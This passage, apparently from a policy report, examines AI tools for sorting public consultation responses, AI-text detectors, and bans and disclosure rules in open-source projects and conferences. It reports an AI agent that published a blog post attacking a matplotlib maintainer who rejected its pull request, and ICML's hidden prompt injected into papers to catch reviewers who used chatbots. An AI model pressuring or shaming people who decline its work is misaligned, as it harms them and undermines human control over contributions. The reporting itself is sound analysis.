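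| Incubator for AI | Disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Incubator for AI | Benefits campaign, first round | Yes | 0.42 to 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Incubator for AI | Benefits campaign, second round | Yes | 0.86 | Not measured |
| Department for Transport | 11 questions that people had coded independently | No | 0.75 | Other measures only |
| Department for Transport | 7 questions from live use | Yes | 0.93 | Other measures only |

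The Incubator concluded from the benefits test that Consult's labels matched the reviewers' labels more often than the reviewers' labels matched each other. This comparison favours the tool, because both reviewers started from its labels. If each reviewer independently changed the labels on a fifth of the responses, and never chose the same new label as the other, the tool would match each reviewer on 80 percent of responses, while the reviewers would match each other on only 64 percent. The actual figures were 73 and 65 percent. They also come from separate rounds, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between.

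The Department for Transport's blind test is better evidence because the human coders had not seen the tool's answers. CAT scored 0.75 in that test, compared with 0.93 when reviewers corrected its labels. Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap, but people also tend to leave plausible labels unchanged. In the blind test, CAT found 90 percent of the labels that people had assigned, and 71 percent of its own labels matched theirs, so it mostly erred by adding too many. Reviewers in live use complained that it sometimes read too much into responses.

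The department also reports that CAT and the human coders agreed on 93 percent of individual decisions in the blind test, but a tool that assigned no labels could score as high. The questions had 15 themes on average, so if a letter mentioned only one, that tool would still agree with the coder about the other 14, or 93 percent. After a correction for chance, CAT's agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which researchers usually call moderate or substantial.

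The campaign responses show how much the results depend on the list of themes. In the first round, people disagreed with each other nearly as much as with Consult, so the themes were probably unclear. Scores rose sharply in the second round, perhaps because the experts had improved the list.

These tools seem good enough for officials who want to know the main concerns. In the Scottish test, Consult's ranking of themes differed from the reviewers' by about one place per theme on average. Even a difference that small could matter if it changes which theme comes first. In the question that Makinson and colleagues chose as an illustration, Consult put one of two themes first by 318 responses to 277, while the reviewers put the other first by 329 to 250.

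### Rare arguments

A US agency must do more than find the main concerns, because a single comment may require an answer. It can learn almost nothing from a tool's average score about whether the tool would catch that comment. Suppose 1,000 letters each mention one common theme and five of them also make a rare point. If the tool labels every common theme correctly but misses the rare point all five times, those five letters score 0.67 and the rest score 1, so the average is 0.998. In the benefits test, the Incubator also excluded themes with less than 5 percent of the responses from its ranking comparison. This was sensible, because small changes in count can move a rare theme several places, but it left out the rare themes that an agency may have to answer.

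The Scottish test gives the most direct evidence that some arguments drop out. Reviewers marked 14 percent of responses "Other", a label for relevant points outside the list. Consult could use that label too, but it did so 47 times, compared with 793 for the reviewers. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded those people as giving no clear reason. The reviewers sometimes used "Other" for general negativity, or by mistake, so fewer arguments were lost than these counts suggest. They later told Makinson and colleagues that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's first, longer list, which means the tool had found these themes and they were lost when the list was shortened. Officials could see both lists when they approved the final version.

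The benefits test went better. Reviewers marked only 4.5 percent of responses as raising something outside the list. The Incubator for AI reasonably took this as a sign that the list had missed no common theme. In a set of 70,738 responses, though, 4.5 percent is about 3,200, and those could include many uncommon themes.

Without human help, CAT found 124 of the 165 main themes that people had identified in the same responses. Another language model judged which themes matched, and it made mistakes too. About half of CAT's themes matched nothing on the human lists. Some were probably errors, and others may have been points that people had missed or thought too minor to include.

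CAT's golden insights are meant to keep rare points from being lost, and reviewers in live use kept most of these insights. CAT's recall was 90 percent against the final human-approved list, but the reviewers had read only a random sample of the responses. If one response in 1,000 contains a particular argument, a sample of 200 has an 18 percent chance of including it. Reviewers could hardly add rare arguments they had never seen, so the 90 percent figure does not measure the share of all rare arguments that CAT caught.

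A model might also lose information by misreading unusual phrasing, such as dialect or broken English. The evaluators found little sign of this. Consult did equally well for people with and without disabilities. The Department for Transport found slightly lower accuracy for people with English as an additional language, but the difference could have been due to chance. The department's test used volunteers from a paid research website, of whom only seven had no qualifications and eleven were 70 or older. It also covered only the labelling, so it did not measure whether some groups' concerns were less likely to become themes. The department cites work by Ashwin and colleagues, who found that language models' errors in coding interviews varied with the interviewee's characteristics, though in no consistent direction.

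Summaries can lose an argument even when they keep its topic. GAO used a language model to summarise the public's suggestions for tax guidance in 2025–2026 and identified five areas of concern. One was "Clarifying employee benefit and insurance regulations". This heading shows that people wrote about the subject, but not what they found unclear or how they wanted the rules to change. GAO adds that other ways of using a model might find more themes.

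People miss rare arguments too. A human team usually draws up its list of themes from an early sample, which the Department for Transport's guidance suggests should be 100 to 200 responses. At best, the team has the same 18 percent chance of catching a rare argument in that sample. But people who later code every response may notice a new point and add it to the list. A model that chooses from a fixed list cannot do that unless someone has given it a way to report what does not fit, and the Scottish test showed that it may not use that option.

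### Bug reports and manuscripts

Issue trackers can use the same methods, with the advantage that software can group crash reports by the line of code where the program failed, whatever words the senders used. Ten reports of the same Linux flaw then become a single entry. Two different bugs can crash a program at the same line, so a maintainer who closes nine reports as duplicates may close one that describes a different bug. That mistake is easier to repair than one in a docket, because the crash will happen again after the first fix and the sender can reopen the report. A commenter whose point disappears from a docket may find out only when the agency publishes the final rule.

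In peer review, software can reasonably sort manuscripts by subject and suggest suitable referees. Ranking manuscripts by merit is much harder. The text-only machine referees in Bichler and Gopal's example flagged corrected drafts almost as often as flawed ones. An editor who used those flags to decide what to read first would have done little better than choosing at random. Summaries can also mislead referees. If a summary leaves out a condition in the main theorem, a referee who reads it before the paper may criticise a claim the author never made.

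### What people still read

The best argument for machine sorting is that every contribution gets some reading. In very large consultations, human analysts sometimes read only a sample. CAT had processed about 200,000 responses by the time of its evaluation, and the Department for Transport estimates that it saved 15,000 hours compared with full human analysis. Even an imperfect machine that processes every response is more likely to pick up an unusual one near the end than a team that stops after 5,000.

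How much people read alongside the machine varies widely. In the Scottish Government's analysis of its *Fairer Council Tax* consultation, three models voted on the themes. Two researchers reviewed the results at least three times for each version of the models, repeating the process until the labels were accurate enough. This keeps people reading the responses but saves them less time.

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry for the UK government, relied more on Consult. It compared the tool with human reviewers on a sample of responses and found that they agreed closely. According to MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025), Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Reviewers in the two Consult tests typically spent 19 to 23 seconds on a response. At that speed,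 the experts could have checked roughly 3,400 to 4,200 responses in 22 hours, or at most about 8 percent of the total. The UK government promises that officials will always review the themes and how Consult sorts responses into them, but they can do this through a dashboard without reading most of what people wrote.

If the software could flag its doubtful labels, people could read those responses first. The Department for Transport tried this using the probabilities the model assigned to its labels, but these were almost the same throughout, even for labels that reviewers judged wrong.

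US agencies also have a legal reason for caution. Lawyers at the IRS told GAO that they would need to assess whether AI analysis of comments satisfies the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency runs little risk if it uses a model to decide what to read first and staff still read everything. If staff read only the model's summary, the agency may struggle to persuade a court that it considered a comment the summary left out.

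Senders will also adapt. The Incubator publishes Consult's code, which lets outsiders inspect how it works but also lets a campaign test its letters before sending them. A response can carry several labels, so a letter that touches on five themes adds to five totals. Since Consult draws its themes from the responses, a large enough campaign can put its own theme on the list, where it competes for space with themes raised by fewer people. The published tests measured agreement on genuine responses, not on text written to steer the tool.

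One protection is to analyse campaign responses separately, as the Incubator did with the benefits campaign. This fails when officials can't tell which responses belong to a campaign because a chatbot has reworded every letter and each one arrives through the ordinary form.

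## Bans on machine-written text and the limits of detection

Some forums ban machine-written contributions so that nobody has to sort or read them. To enforce the ban, someone has to show that a machine wrote a particular text. Detection software can help, but when most contributions come from people, even an accurate detector wrongly flags many human-written texts.

### Bans in open-source projects

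Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024 over copyright, quality and ethical concerns. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, followed in 2025. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the maintainers doubted that anyone could certify this for a model's output. Other projects have narrower rules. LLVM bars the use of AI tools on bugs reserved for beginners, and matplotlib, a Python charting library, requires contributors to be human.

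In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun sent matplotlib a pull request for a small speed improvement. The account belonged to an AI agent, a program in which a language model takes actions by itself. The project had labelled the task a "Good first issue", meaning it suited newcomers, according to the developer Willison (2026) in *12th February 2026*. *First Open Source Contribution*, a post on the agent's own blog (Rathbun, 2026), says the agent first replaced all 52 uses of a slow function across 20 files. The automatic checks failed almost immediately because the replacement did not work for every shape of data. The pull request's description ended up covering only the replacements it listed as safe (crabby-rathbun, 2026).

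Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request, explaining in one sentence that the agent's website identified it as an AI agent and that the task was for people. The agent responded with a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". According to the software company Telerik, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice in the post and compared its rejected patch favourably with his own speed improvements. Shambaugh replied politely on the pull request that speed was only one of the project's goals and that maintainers also had to consider the burden of review and bring in new programmers.

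On his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh called the agent's post a "hit piece" meant to shame him into accepting the code. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they had supervised it very little, according to a follow-up in the blog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* noted that some press coverage contained quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to Shambaugh.

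The rule let Shambaugh close the request without judging the code, but he still faced an argument. Matplotlib may have lost a small but valid improvement to keep the task for a beginner. Shambaugh could apply the rule only because the agent's website identified it as an AI agent. If the operator had told the agent to pose as a person, the maintainers would probably have reviewed the patch like any other.

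### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have written more detailed rules. In August 2025, the English-language site let administrators delete obviously AI-generated articles without the usual week of discussion. Editors wanted to remove bogus articles as fast as others could generate them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*.

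On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia editors banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the previous guideline had covered only new articles generated from scratch. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes two exceptions to the new ban. Editors may accept a model's basic copyedits to their own writing after checking them, and they may use models to translate articles from other Wikipedias under separate rules. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, was worried about agents as well as people. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles, and Lebleu pointed out that an agent can keep working 24 hours a day.

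Wikipedia has a separate rule for talk pages, where editors argue about what articles should contain. According to its information page on large language models, editors may strike out or hide comments that a model obviously generated, and repeat offenders risk a block. Someone writing in a second language may still use a model to check grammar or translate unfamiliar words. Allowing this help while restricting generated comments is close to Feng's distinction between assisted expression and delegated judgment.

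The ban also changes who has to do the checking. Once editors are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote a passage, they can remove it without finding a specific error, and anyone who wants to restore it has to show that it meets Wikipedia's standards. This can save editors a lot of work. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes an article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, whose AI-written paragraphs cited real German and French works. An editor had to look up sources in both languages to discover that the citations were off-topic and that the French one was about a different creature.

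Editors still need a way to tell whether a model wrote a text. They keep a list of typical stylistic signs, but style alone does not justify sanctions because some people naturally write that way. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* adds that editors should consider whether the text follows the content policies and what else its author has recently changed. A high detector score is not a valid reason for speedy deletion either, as 林 reports. According to Wikipedia's information page, the origin of a text is often uncertain, but some cases are clear, such as when a prolific author, when asked, says the articles are AI-generated. Since September 2026 the site's visual editor has also warned people who paste in text that still carries a chatbot's metadata, though anyone who wants to avoid detection can strip the metadata and deny using AI.

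### How a detector scores text

Early detectors mostly measured how predictable a text was. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. After "The cat sat on the", for example, it gives "mat" a high probability and "theorem" a very low one. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so these detectors classified a passage with few unlikely words as probably machine-written.

Many newer detectors are classifiers. Developers train a neural network on many human-written and machine-written passages so that it can give a new passage a score, typically between 0 and 1. The detector flags passages that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives (human contributions wrongly flagged as machine-written) but misses more machine text.

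Pangram, a commercial detector, divides a document into overlapping windows of text and scores each one separately. This can show which part of a long document a machine may have written, but it also creates more chances for a false flag. If each of 17 windows in a human-written document had an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one would be 16 percent. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, but a long comment would still be more likely to be falsely flagged than a short one.

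### What the error rates mean

Suppose a forum receives 20,000 comments, 2 percent of them machine-written. A detector catches 90 percent of the machine-written comments and wrongly flags 1 percent of the human ones. It therefore flags 360 of the 400 machine-written comments and 196 of the 19,600 human ones. Even with a false-positive rate of only 1 percent, people wrote about 35 percent of the flagged comments.

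The share of false accusations depends heavily on how common machine text is. The same detector would give these results for 20,000 comments:

| Machine-written share | Machine comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 36 | 200 | 85% |
| 2% | 360 | 196 | 35% |
| 20% | 3,600 | 160 | 4% |

If a ban persuades most people to stop sending machine text, the forum moves up this table and should trust each flag less. Catching more of the remaining machine text barely makes the flags more reliable. In the 2 percent case, a third of them would still be wrong with a catch rate of 99 percent, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would reduce that share to about 5 percent.

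The same arithmetic applies to human readers. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models correctly judged whether AI had written an article about 90 percent of the time. Even at that accuracy, far more than one in ten of their accusations can be false. Suppose such a reader is equally accurate on both kinds of article and looks at 100, of which AI wrote ten. The reader correctly flags nine of the ten AI articles and wrongly flags nine of the 90 human ones, so half the accusations are false.

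### A scan of two FCC proceedings

For Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, researchers ran Pangram on every comment in two proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator. One concerned moving telephone networks to internet technology and had 61 comments. The other concerned satellite licensing and had 83. (The institute had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write up the results, and acknowledged the irony.)

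Pangram classified 131 of the 144 comments, or 91 percent, as fully human. It classified two as fully AI-generated and found some signs of AI in the other 11. It flagged 4.6 percent of the text windows in the telephone proceeding and 1.2 percent in the satellite one.

A detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate would wrongly flag one or two of 144 human-written comments, so the two flags are weak evidence that anyone sent a fully AI-written comment. The scan is better evidence that such comments were rare, because even if Pangram had missed half of them, there would be only about four. But most of these comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations with something specific to argue. The institute expects AI floods to appear in proceedings that attract mass comments, like the IRS proposal on digital assets.

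### Second-language writers and edited text

Detectors that look for predictable wording can be unfair to people writing in a second language, who often use common words and simple constructions. In 2023 a Stanford team led by Weixin Liang tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of the essays as AI-generated, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

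These detectors are now several years old, and a newer test had much better results. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university classes write for Wikipedia, ran the detector Pangram on years of past student work. Sage Ross, its technology chief, said Pangram flagged nothing from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The remark appears in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), a report on a panel that also included Pangram's chief executive. The older work is a good test for false positives because students almost certainly wrote it themselves.

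However, finding no false positives does not prove that the false-positive rate is zero. If the test had covered 1,000 older assignments, the true rate could still have been as high as about 0.3 percent. Wiki Education also gave no separate figure for students writing in a second language, so the test does not show whether newer detectors still wrongly flag their work more often.

At two universities, instructors who use Pangram treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history, told the panel that in every flagged text he could find something that the cited source did not support. That suggests flags are useful for choosing what to check, although an equally close look at unflagged work would probably find some bad citations too. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing, traced some flags to AI text that was already in the Wikipedia article before the student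 edited it, so Pangram may have correctly flagged text that the student did not write.

Detectors can make errors in both directions when text has been edited. They may miss a chatbot's draft that a person has reworded, and they may flag a person's own draft after a chatbot has corrected the grammar. The Technology Policy Institute warns that one detector, Pangram, may flag text that someone merely edited with AI. Since Wikipedia allows basic AI copyediting, an editor could follow its rules and still get a high score for AI-written text.

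A filing by the satellite company Embratel in the FCC scan shows how hard a mixed result is to interpret. Pangram scored the first seven of its 17 windows at 4 percent or less, but seven of the last ten scored above 50 percent. The early windows covered matters such as foreign ownership and surety bonds, while the highest score, 79 percent, went to a numbered list of proposals about reporting satellite positions. The institute interprets this to mean that lawyers wrote the core arguments and used AI to draft the more routine parts. This is plausible, but routine legal prose might also score high when people write it themselves. The scores alone can't settle which explanation is right, and neither explanation would give an agency a reason to ignore the proposals.

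### AI-written reviews at ICLR

Conferences face the same problem with peer review, where authors expect an expert to have read their paper. For its 2026 conference, ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. After complaints about poor AI-written papers and reviews, the organisers said they would use detectors to find suspicious cases. ICLR would act on a suspected paper only if a senior reviewer overseeing it found concrete evidence, such as invented references or false claims. Authors could report bad reviews confidentially, and the reviewers responsible could have their own papers rejected.

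The organisers did not estimate how many reviews were AI-written. The website AI Productivity cites an outside analysis that put the share at 21 percent. A detector's occasional mistakes could hardly account for a figure that high. If the analysis used a detector with the error rates in the example above, a true share of about 22 percent would produce flags on 21 percent of reviews, and fewer than one flag in 25 would be wrong. Even so, there would be about 590 false accusations across the conference's 76,139 reviews. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to estimate how common AI text is without being accurate enough to justify punishing individuals.

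The 21 percent figure also depends on what the detector counted. If it flagged reviews in which AI had only polished the English, fewer than 21 percent of reviewers had let AI judge the paper for them.

### Hidden phrases at ICML

The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) punished individuals, but based on much stronger evidence than writing style. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers had offered reviewers two policies. Policy A forbade any use of language models. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

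Authors could also require Policy A for their own papers. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, any reviewer who was an author of such a paper had to be willing to follow Policy A too. Some reviewers may therefore have accepted the stricter rule because a co-author wanted it.

To catch violations, the organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. In the paper's PDF, they hid an instruction that a language model would read but a person would not see, telling the model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in its answer would usually submit both phrases without noticing. Since the chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. A person then checked every match in case the reviewer had found the instruction and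 was reporting it.

The organisers found and deleted 795 reviews containing the hidden phrases, about 1 percent of all reviews. These were written by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of those people, 398 were reviewing on behalf of an active submission's authors, so the organisers also rejected the 497 papers involved, about 2 percent of submissions. The first version of the announcement had wrongly linked all 506 people to the rejected papers. Fifty-one people had used AI in more than half of their reviews, so the organisers removed them as reviewers and deleted all their reviews.

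Agarwal and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.0001 that the hidden-phrase method had wrongly flagged even one Policy A review. An ordinary detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate, run on every review, could have wrongly flagged nearly as many reviews as the hidden-phrase method caught.

But the method misses many violations. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time, but a reviewer could remove it or edit the phrases out. The trick was also publicly known for almost the entire review period. The 795 reviews are therefore a minimum, and mostly came from careless people. They are not directly comparable with the 21 percent estimate for ICLR, which came from a different method and a conference that allowed disclosed AI use.

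A forum post titled *AI's latest casualty* argues that the 51 heaviest offenders had probably let a chatbot do their thinking. This seems likely, but a reviewer might also have formed an opinion and then asked the chatbot to read the PDF and write up that opinion. Policy A forbade both, and the organisers declined to judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

The penalties also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Co-authors lost papers because of one person's reviewing, and some of those papers already had a full set of reviews. Other papers lost reviews that had to be replaced. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference may also give offenders' names to other conferences and journals that ask for them.

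### The case for and against bans

Supporters of bans mainly want a rule they can apply without debating every contribution. Hannah Clover, a Wikipedia editor, told Adair that she liked the new guideline because it was simple and clear. Wikipedia's information page acknowledges that editors could already remove bad AI text under older policies on sources and neutrality. But someone who generated fifty paragraphs in an hour could ask editors to find the fault in each one, which would take more than eight hours at ten minutes a paragraph. With the ban, editors need to establish only that a model wrote the text, and the contributor can settle that by answering honestly.

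Some supporters also value human writing for its own sake. An influential editor known as Barkeep49 hopes readers will see the advantages of an encyclopedia written by people. David Lovett, another veteran editor, thinks the rule should be stricter. Peer review also raises the question of consent, since authors may not want reviewers to give their unpublished work to a chatbot.

Critics object that a ban targets the tool rather than the quality of the contribution. A ban can make a project reject a working patch or a conference delete a perceptive review. This objection is most convincing for code, which maintainers can test, and weaker for peer review or a talk page, where readers want a particular person's view.

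Enforcement is a harder problem, because a ban mostly catches people who are honest or careless, such as the author who admits using AI or the reviewer who pastes a chatbot's answer unread. A careful offender can edit the text and deny using AI. Supporters can reply that a ban need not catch everyone to reduce the amount of machine-written text, because many people follow rules that nobody checks. They may be right, but nobody can tell from the number of violations caught at ICML how many other reviewers kept their promise.

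Forums can reduce the harm by using detectors only to choose what to check, as ICLR did, and by punishing people only on better evidence. They then have to do much of the reading that the ban was meant to save. A ban also discourages people from disclosing that they used AI. A Wikipedia author who admits to it may lose every article. If the author denies it, editors may have only a suspicious style as evidence and have to go back to checking the citations one by one.

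## Disclosure and responsibility rules

Most open-source projects with written rules about AI allow people to use it if they meet certain conditions, called provenance requirements. Contributors may have to say that they used AI, say what they used it for, or promise that a person understands the work and will answer for it. These requirements serve different purposes, though people often treat them as one rule about transparency. A contributor can honestly label a patch as AI-generated without understanding any of it, or understand every line and never mention AI.

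### Labels, descriptions and signatures

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, reproduce the rules of Ghostty, a terminal program whose maintainers impose all three requirements. Contributors must disclose "AI usage in any form", name the tool and state how much of the work it did. They must also be able to explain, without help from an AI tool, what their changes do and how they affect the rest of the program. (Ghostty's system of vouching for contributors comes up later.)

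Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, put the requirements on separate lines. Each commit, or recorded change to the code, has a permanent message that ends with a few tags. Under the AI rule that came with Linux 7.0, developers who had used AI were to add a tag such as `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`, which names a model and two code-checking tools. Kernel developer Christian Brauner shortened this to `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse` in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026), arguing that model names gave AI companies free advertising and reviewers little or no useful information.

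Reviewers can't tell from either version what the AI did. David Hildenbrand (2026), replying to Brauner, suggested adding a comment, with examples ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) found it easy to teach an AI agent to write such notes itself, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`.

A different tag, `Signed-off-by`, records who is responsible. The person who adds it certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, allows only humans to add this tag and requires them to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

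Suppose a developer named Ana asks a model to write a sorting function and its tests. She ends her commit message with `Assisted-by: LLM [codegen, tests]` and `Signed-off-by: Ana`. The reviewer can tell from the note in brackets that a model wrote both the function and the tests, so the tests may share the function's mistakes. The signature shows the reviewer that Ana is the person to question. If she had written only `Assisted-by: LLM`, the reviewer would not know whether the model had written everything or only corrected her spelling.

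Some projects require contributors to take responsibility for their code but reject one form of disclosure. The maintainers of requests, a Python library, tell contributors to take ownership of every line and to remove any tag that lists an AI as co-author. Some coding agents add these tags by default.

### What projects ask for

Hora and Robbes searched the contribution guides of 1,000 popular, active GitHub repositories for terms such as "LLM" and "generative AI", and read the matches by hand. They found AI policies in 118 repositories. Of these policies, 51 percent welcomed AI, 27 percent permitted it, and 22 percent discouraged it. Just over half (51 percent) required disclosure, and 74 percent required a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews and understands the work before sending it.

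These figures are shares of the projects with policies. Across all 1,000 repositories, Hora and Robbes found a disclosure requirement in only 60, or 6 percent. Some of those requirements are closer to requests. For example, they list Electron, a toolkit for desktop programs, as requiring disclosure, but its maintainers only "encourage" it.

Many of the rules also leave contributors to guess when they apply. Hora and Robbes found rules that cover "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful" use without defining those terms. If AI wrote 30 lines of a 200-line patch, one honest contributor might disclose it and another might not. The maintainers of Godot, a game engine, presume that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial unless someone shows otherwise. They also consider the change's complexity, the part of the engine it touches and the contributor's experience, which matter because one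 wrong line in a password check can do more harm than a hundred in a help page.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) extended the survey in September to 2,000 repositories and 36 well-known projects and organisations.

| | Hora and Robbes (May) | Hora and colleagues (September) |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies found | 118 | 281 |
| Allow AI | 78% | 83.3%, for code |
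| Oppose AI | 22% discourage it | 14.9% forbid it, for code |
| Require disclosure | 51% | 48.8% |
| Say disclosure is unnecessary | 3% | 4.6% |
| Require human involvement | 74% | 67.3%, at a high level |
| Hold the contributor accountable | Not counted | 43.4% |

Hora and colleagues take the rise from 78 to 83.3 percent as an early sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive. The comparison is weak because the second sample included different projects, and its count covered only outright bans, while the first also covered policies that merely discouraged AI.

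The larger survey shows that disclosure rules have little in common. Of the places policies named for disclosure, 65 percent were the pull request's description and 27 percent were the commit message. Of the requirements for what to disclose, 46 percent were for a description of the AI use, 33 percent for the agent's name and only 13 percent for the extent of its work. A contributor who moves between projects can easily break a rule by following the previous project's habits. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) found the same variation among large organisations, some of which require only disclosure while others require human involvement or deal only with licensing.

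### Rules about coming in

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines what these rules are for, drawing on the public rules of 67 open-source projects and communities and the discussions in which maintainers justified them. Grouped by main approach, 14 projects tried to keep AI-generated work out, 40 admitted it under special conditions such as disclosure and human accountability, and 13 relied on ordinary quality standards that apply whatever tools people use.

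Yang and colleagues conclude that projects are moving their checks from code review to the point of submission. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, requires every pull request to have an associated "actionable" issue. Kornia, a computer-vision library, requires contributors to paste in their test logs when they change how the software works. Neither rule depends on detecting AI, and both make the sender do some work before a maintainer has to read the code. On this view, maintainers are mainly governing how contributions come in, and have had to tighten existing rules because of AI.

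That describes the direction of change better than it describes the current rules, since 54 of the 67 projects still treated AI as a special case. Yang and colleagues also looked for projects with policies and then followed links to others, so their counts do not represent open source as a whole. They studied written policies, which may differ from what maintainers enforce. Still, in *You can contribute if you*, a separate study of AI policies, Robles (2026) identified similar aims, including protecting maintainers' attention and keeping contributors accountable.

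### Who admits to using AI

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, added a form requiring people who reported security flaws to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting AI use, according to Brockmeier (2026) in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk by Stenberg. He also tried banning reporters who used AI, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat but did not end the bad reports.

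Curl was a hard test of whether people would disclose AI use, because reporters could earn up to $10,000 for a critical flaw and admitting they had used AI could only make the team more suspicious. The evidence is also limited to one maintainer's recollection of a few reports. The Linux kernel offers a much larger test, without rewards for individual patches.

By October 2026, about 10 percent of the 18,533 commits in the coming Linux 7.3 had an `Assisted-by` tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Developers believed that AI use was much more common, but nobody had measured it. If the true share were 40 percent, then of every 100 commits, 10 would have the tag and 30 would have involved AI without a tag. A reviewer should then assume that an untagged commit had a one-in-three chance of involving AI (30 of 90), not much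 lower than the 40 percent chance for any commit.

Kernel developers disagree about why people leave the tag out. Jonathan Corbet (2026) blamed ignorance of the rule. When he asked documentation contributors where their work came from, they tended to admit to using AI, apologise and add the tag from then on. Jakub Kicinski (2026) thought that inexperienced developers who trust a model's output were the least likely to disclose that they had used one, because they were ashamed or wanted full credit. He was already removing model names from the commits he handled because he considered the names advertising.

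If Kicinski is right, the tag could point reviewers to the wrong patches. In an invented example, 60 of 100 AI-assisted patches come from careful developers and 40 from careless ones. If half of the careful developers use the tag but only one in ten of the careless ones does, reviewers who take extra care with the 34 tagged patches would catch only four of the 40 careless ones. Neither Kicinski nor Corbet counted cases, but their explanations call for different remedies. A reminder may work on people who have never heard of the rule, but it will do little for people who are hiding something.

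In July 2026 Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, proposed dropping the requirement because many people ignored it and nobody had a clear purpose for the data. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in a message that Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) quoted. Kroah-Hartman wanted to know which patches were AI-assisted so he could review them accordingly, and said the tag was already useful in his parts of the kernel.

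By October he had changed his mind and supported Sasha Levin's new proposal to remove the tag. Levin had originally pushed for written AI rules. At the 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, he had promised to write down the group's consensus but not to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The proposal had not taken effect when Linuxiac reported on it in mid-October, but the kernel's page on AI assistants no longer contains the tagging rule.

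Kernel maintainers still ask about AI. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, they want to know how a developer made a patch but would rather read this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches to reviewers. Reviewers would then have the information they need without it becoming part of each commit.

### The price of admitting it

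Disclosing AI assistance is useful when it leads reviewers to examine the work more closely. But closer review also gives contributors a reason not to disclose, because it means more questions, a longer wait and perhaps a lower chance of acceptance.

Suppose a project accepts 50 percent of unlabelled patches, but only 40 percent of equally good patches labelled as AI-assisted. If maintainers catch and reject a fifth of the contributors who hide their AI use, hiding it also gives a 40 percent chance of acceptance. If they catch fewer than a fifth, hiding it gives a better chance than disclosing it. In general, if a is the acceptance rate without a label and d is the rate with one, hiding AI use improves the chance of acceptance whenever the chance of getting caught is less than 1 − d/a.

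This assumes that a contributor who gets caught loses only that patch. A developer with ten years in the project also risks their reputation, while someone with a new account risks very little. That fits Brauner's impression that most people other than the core contributors do not bother to disclose.

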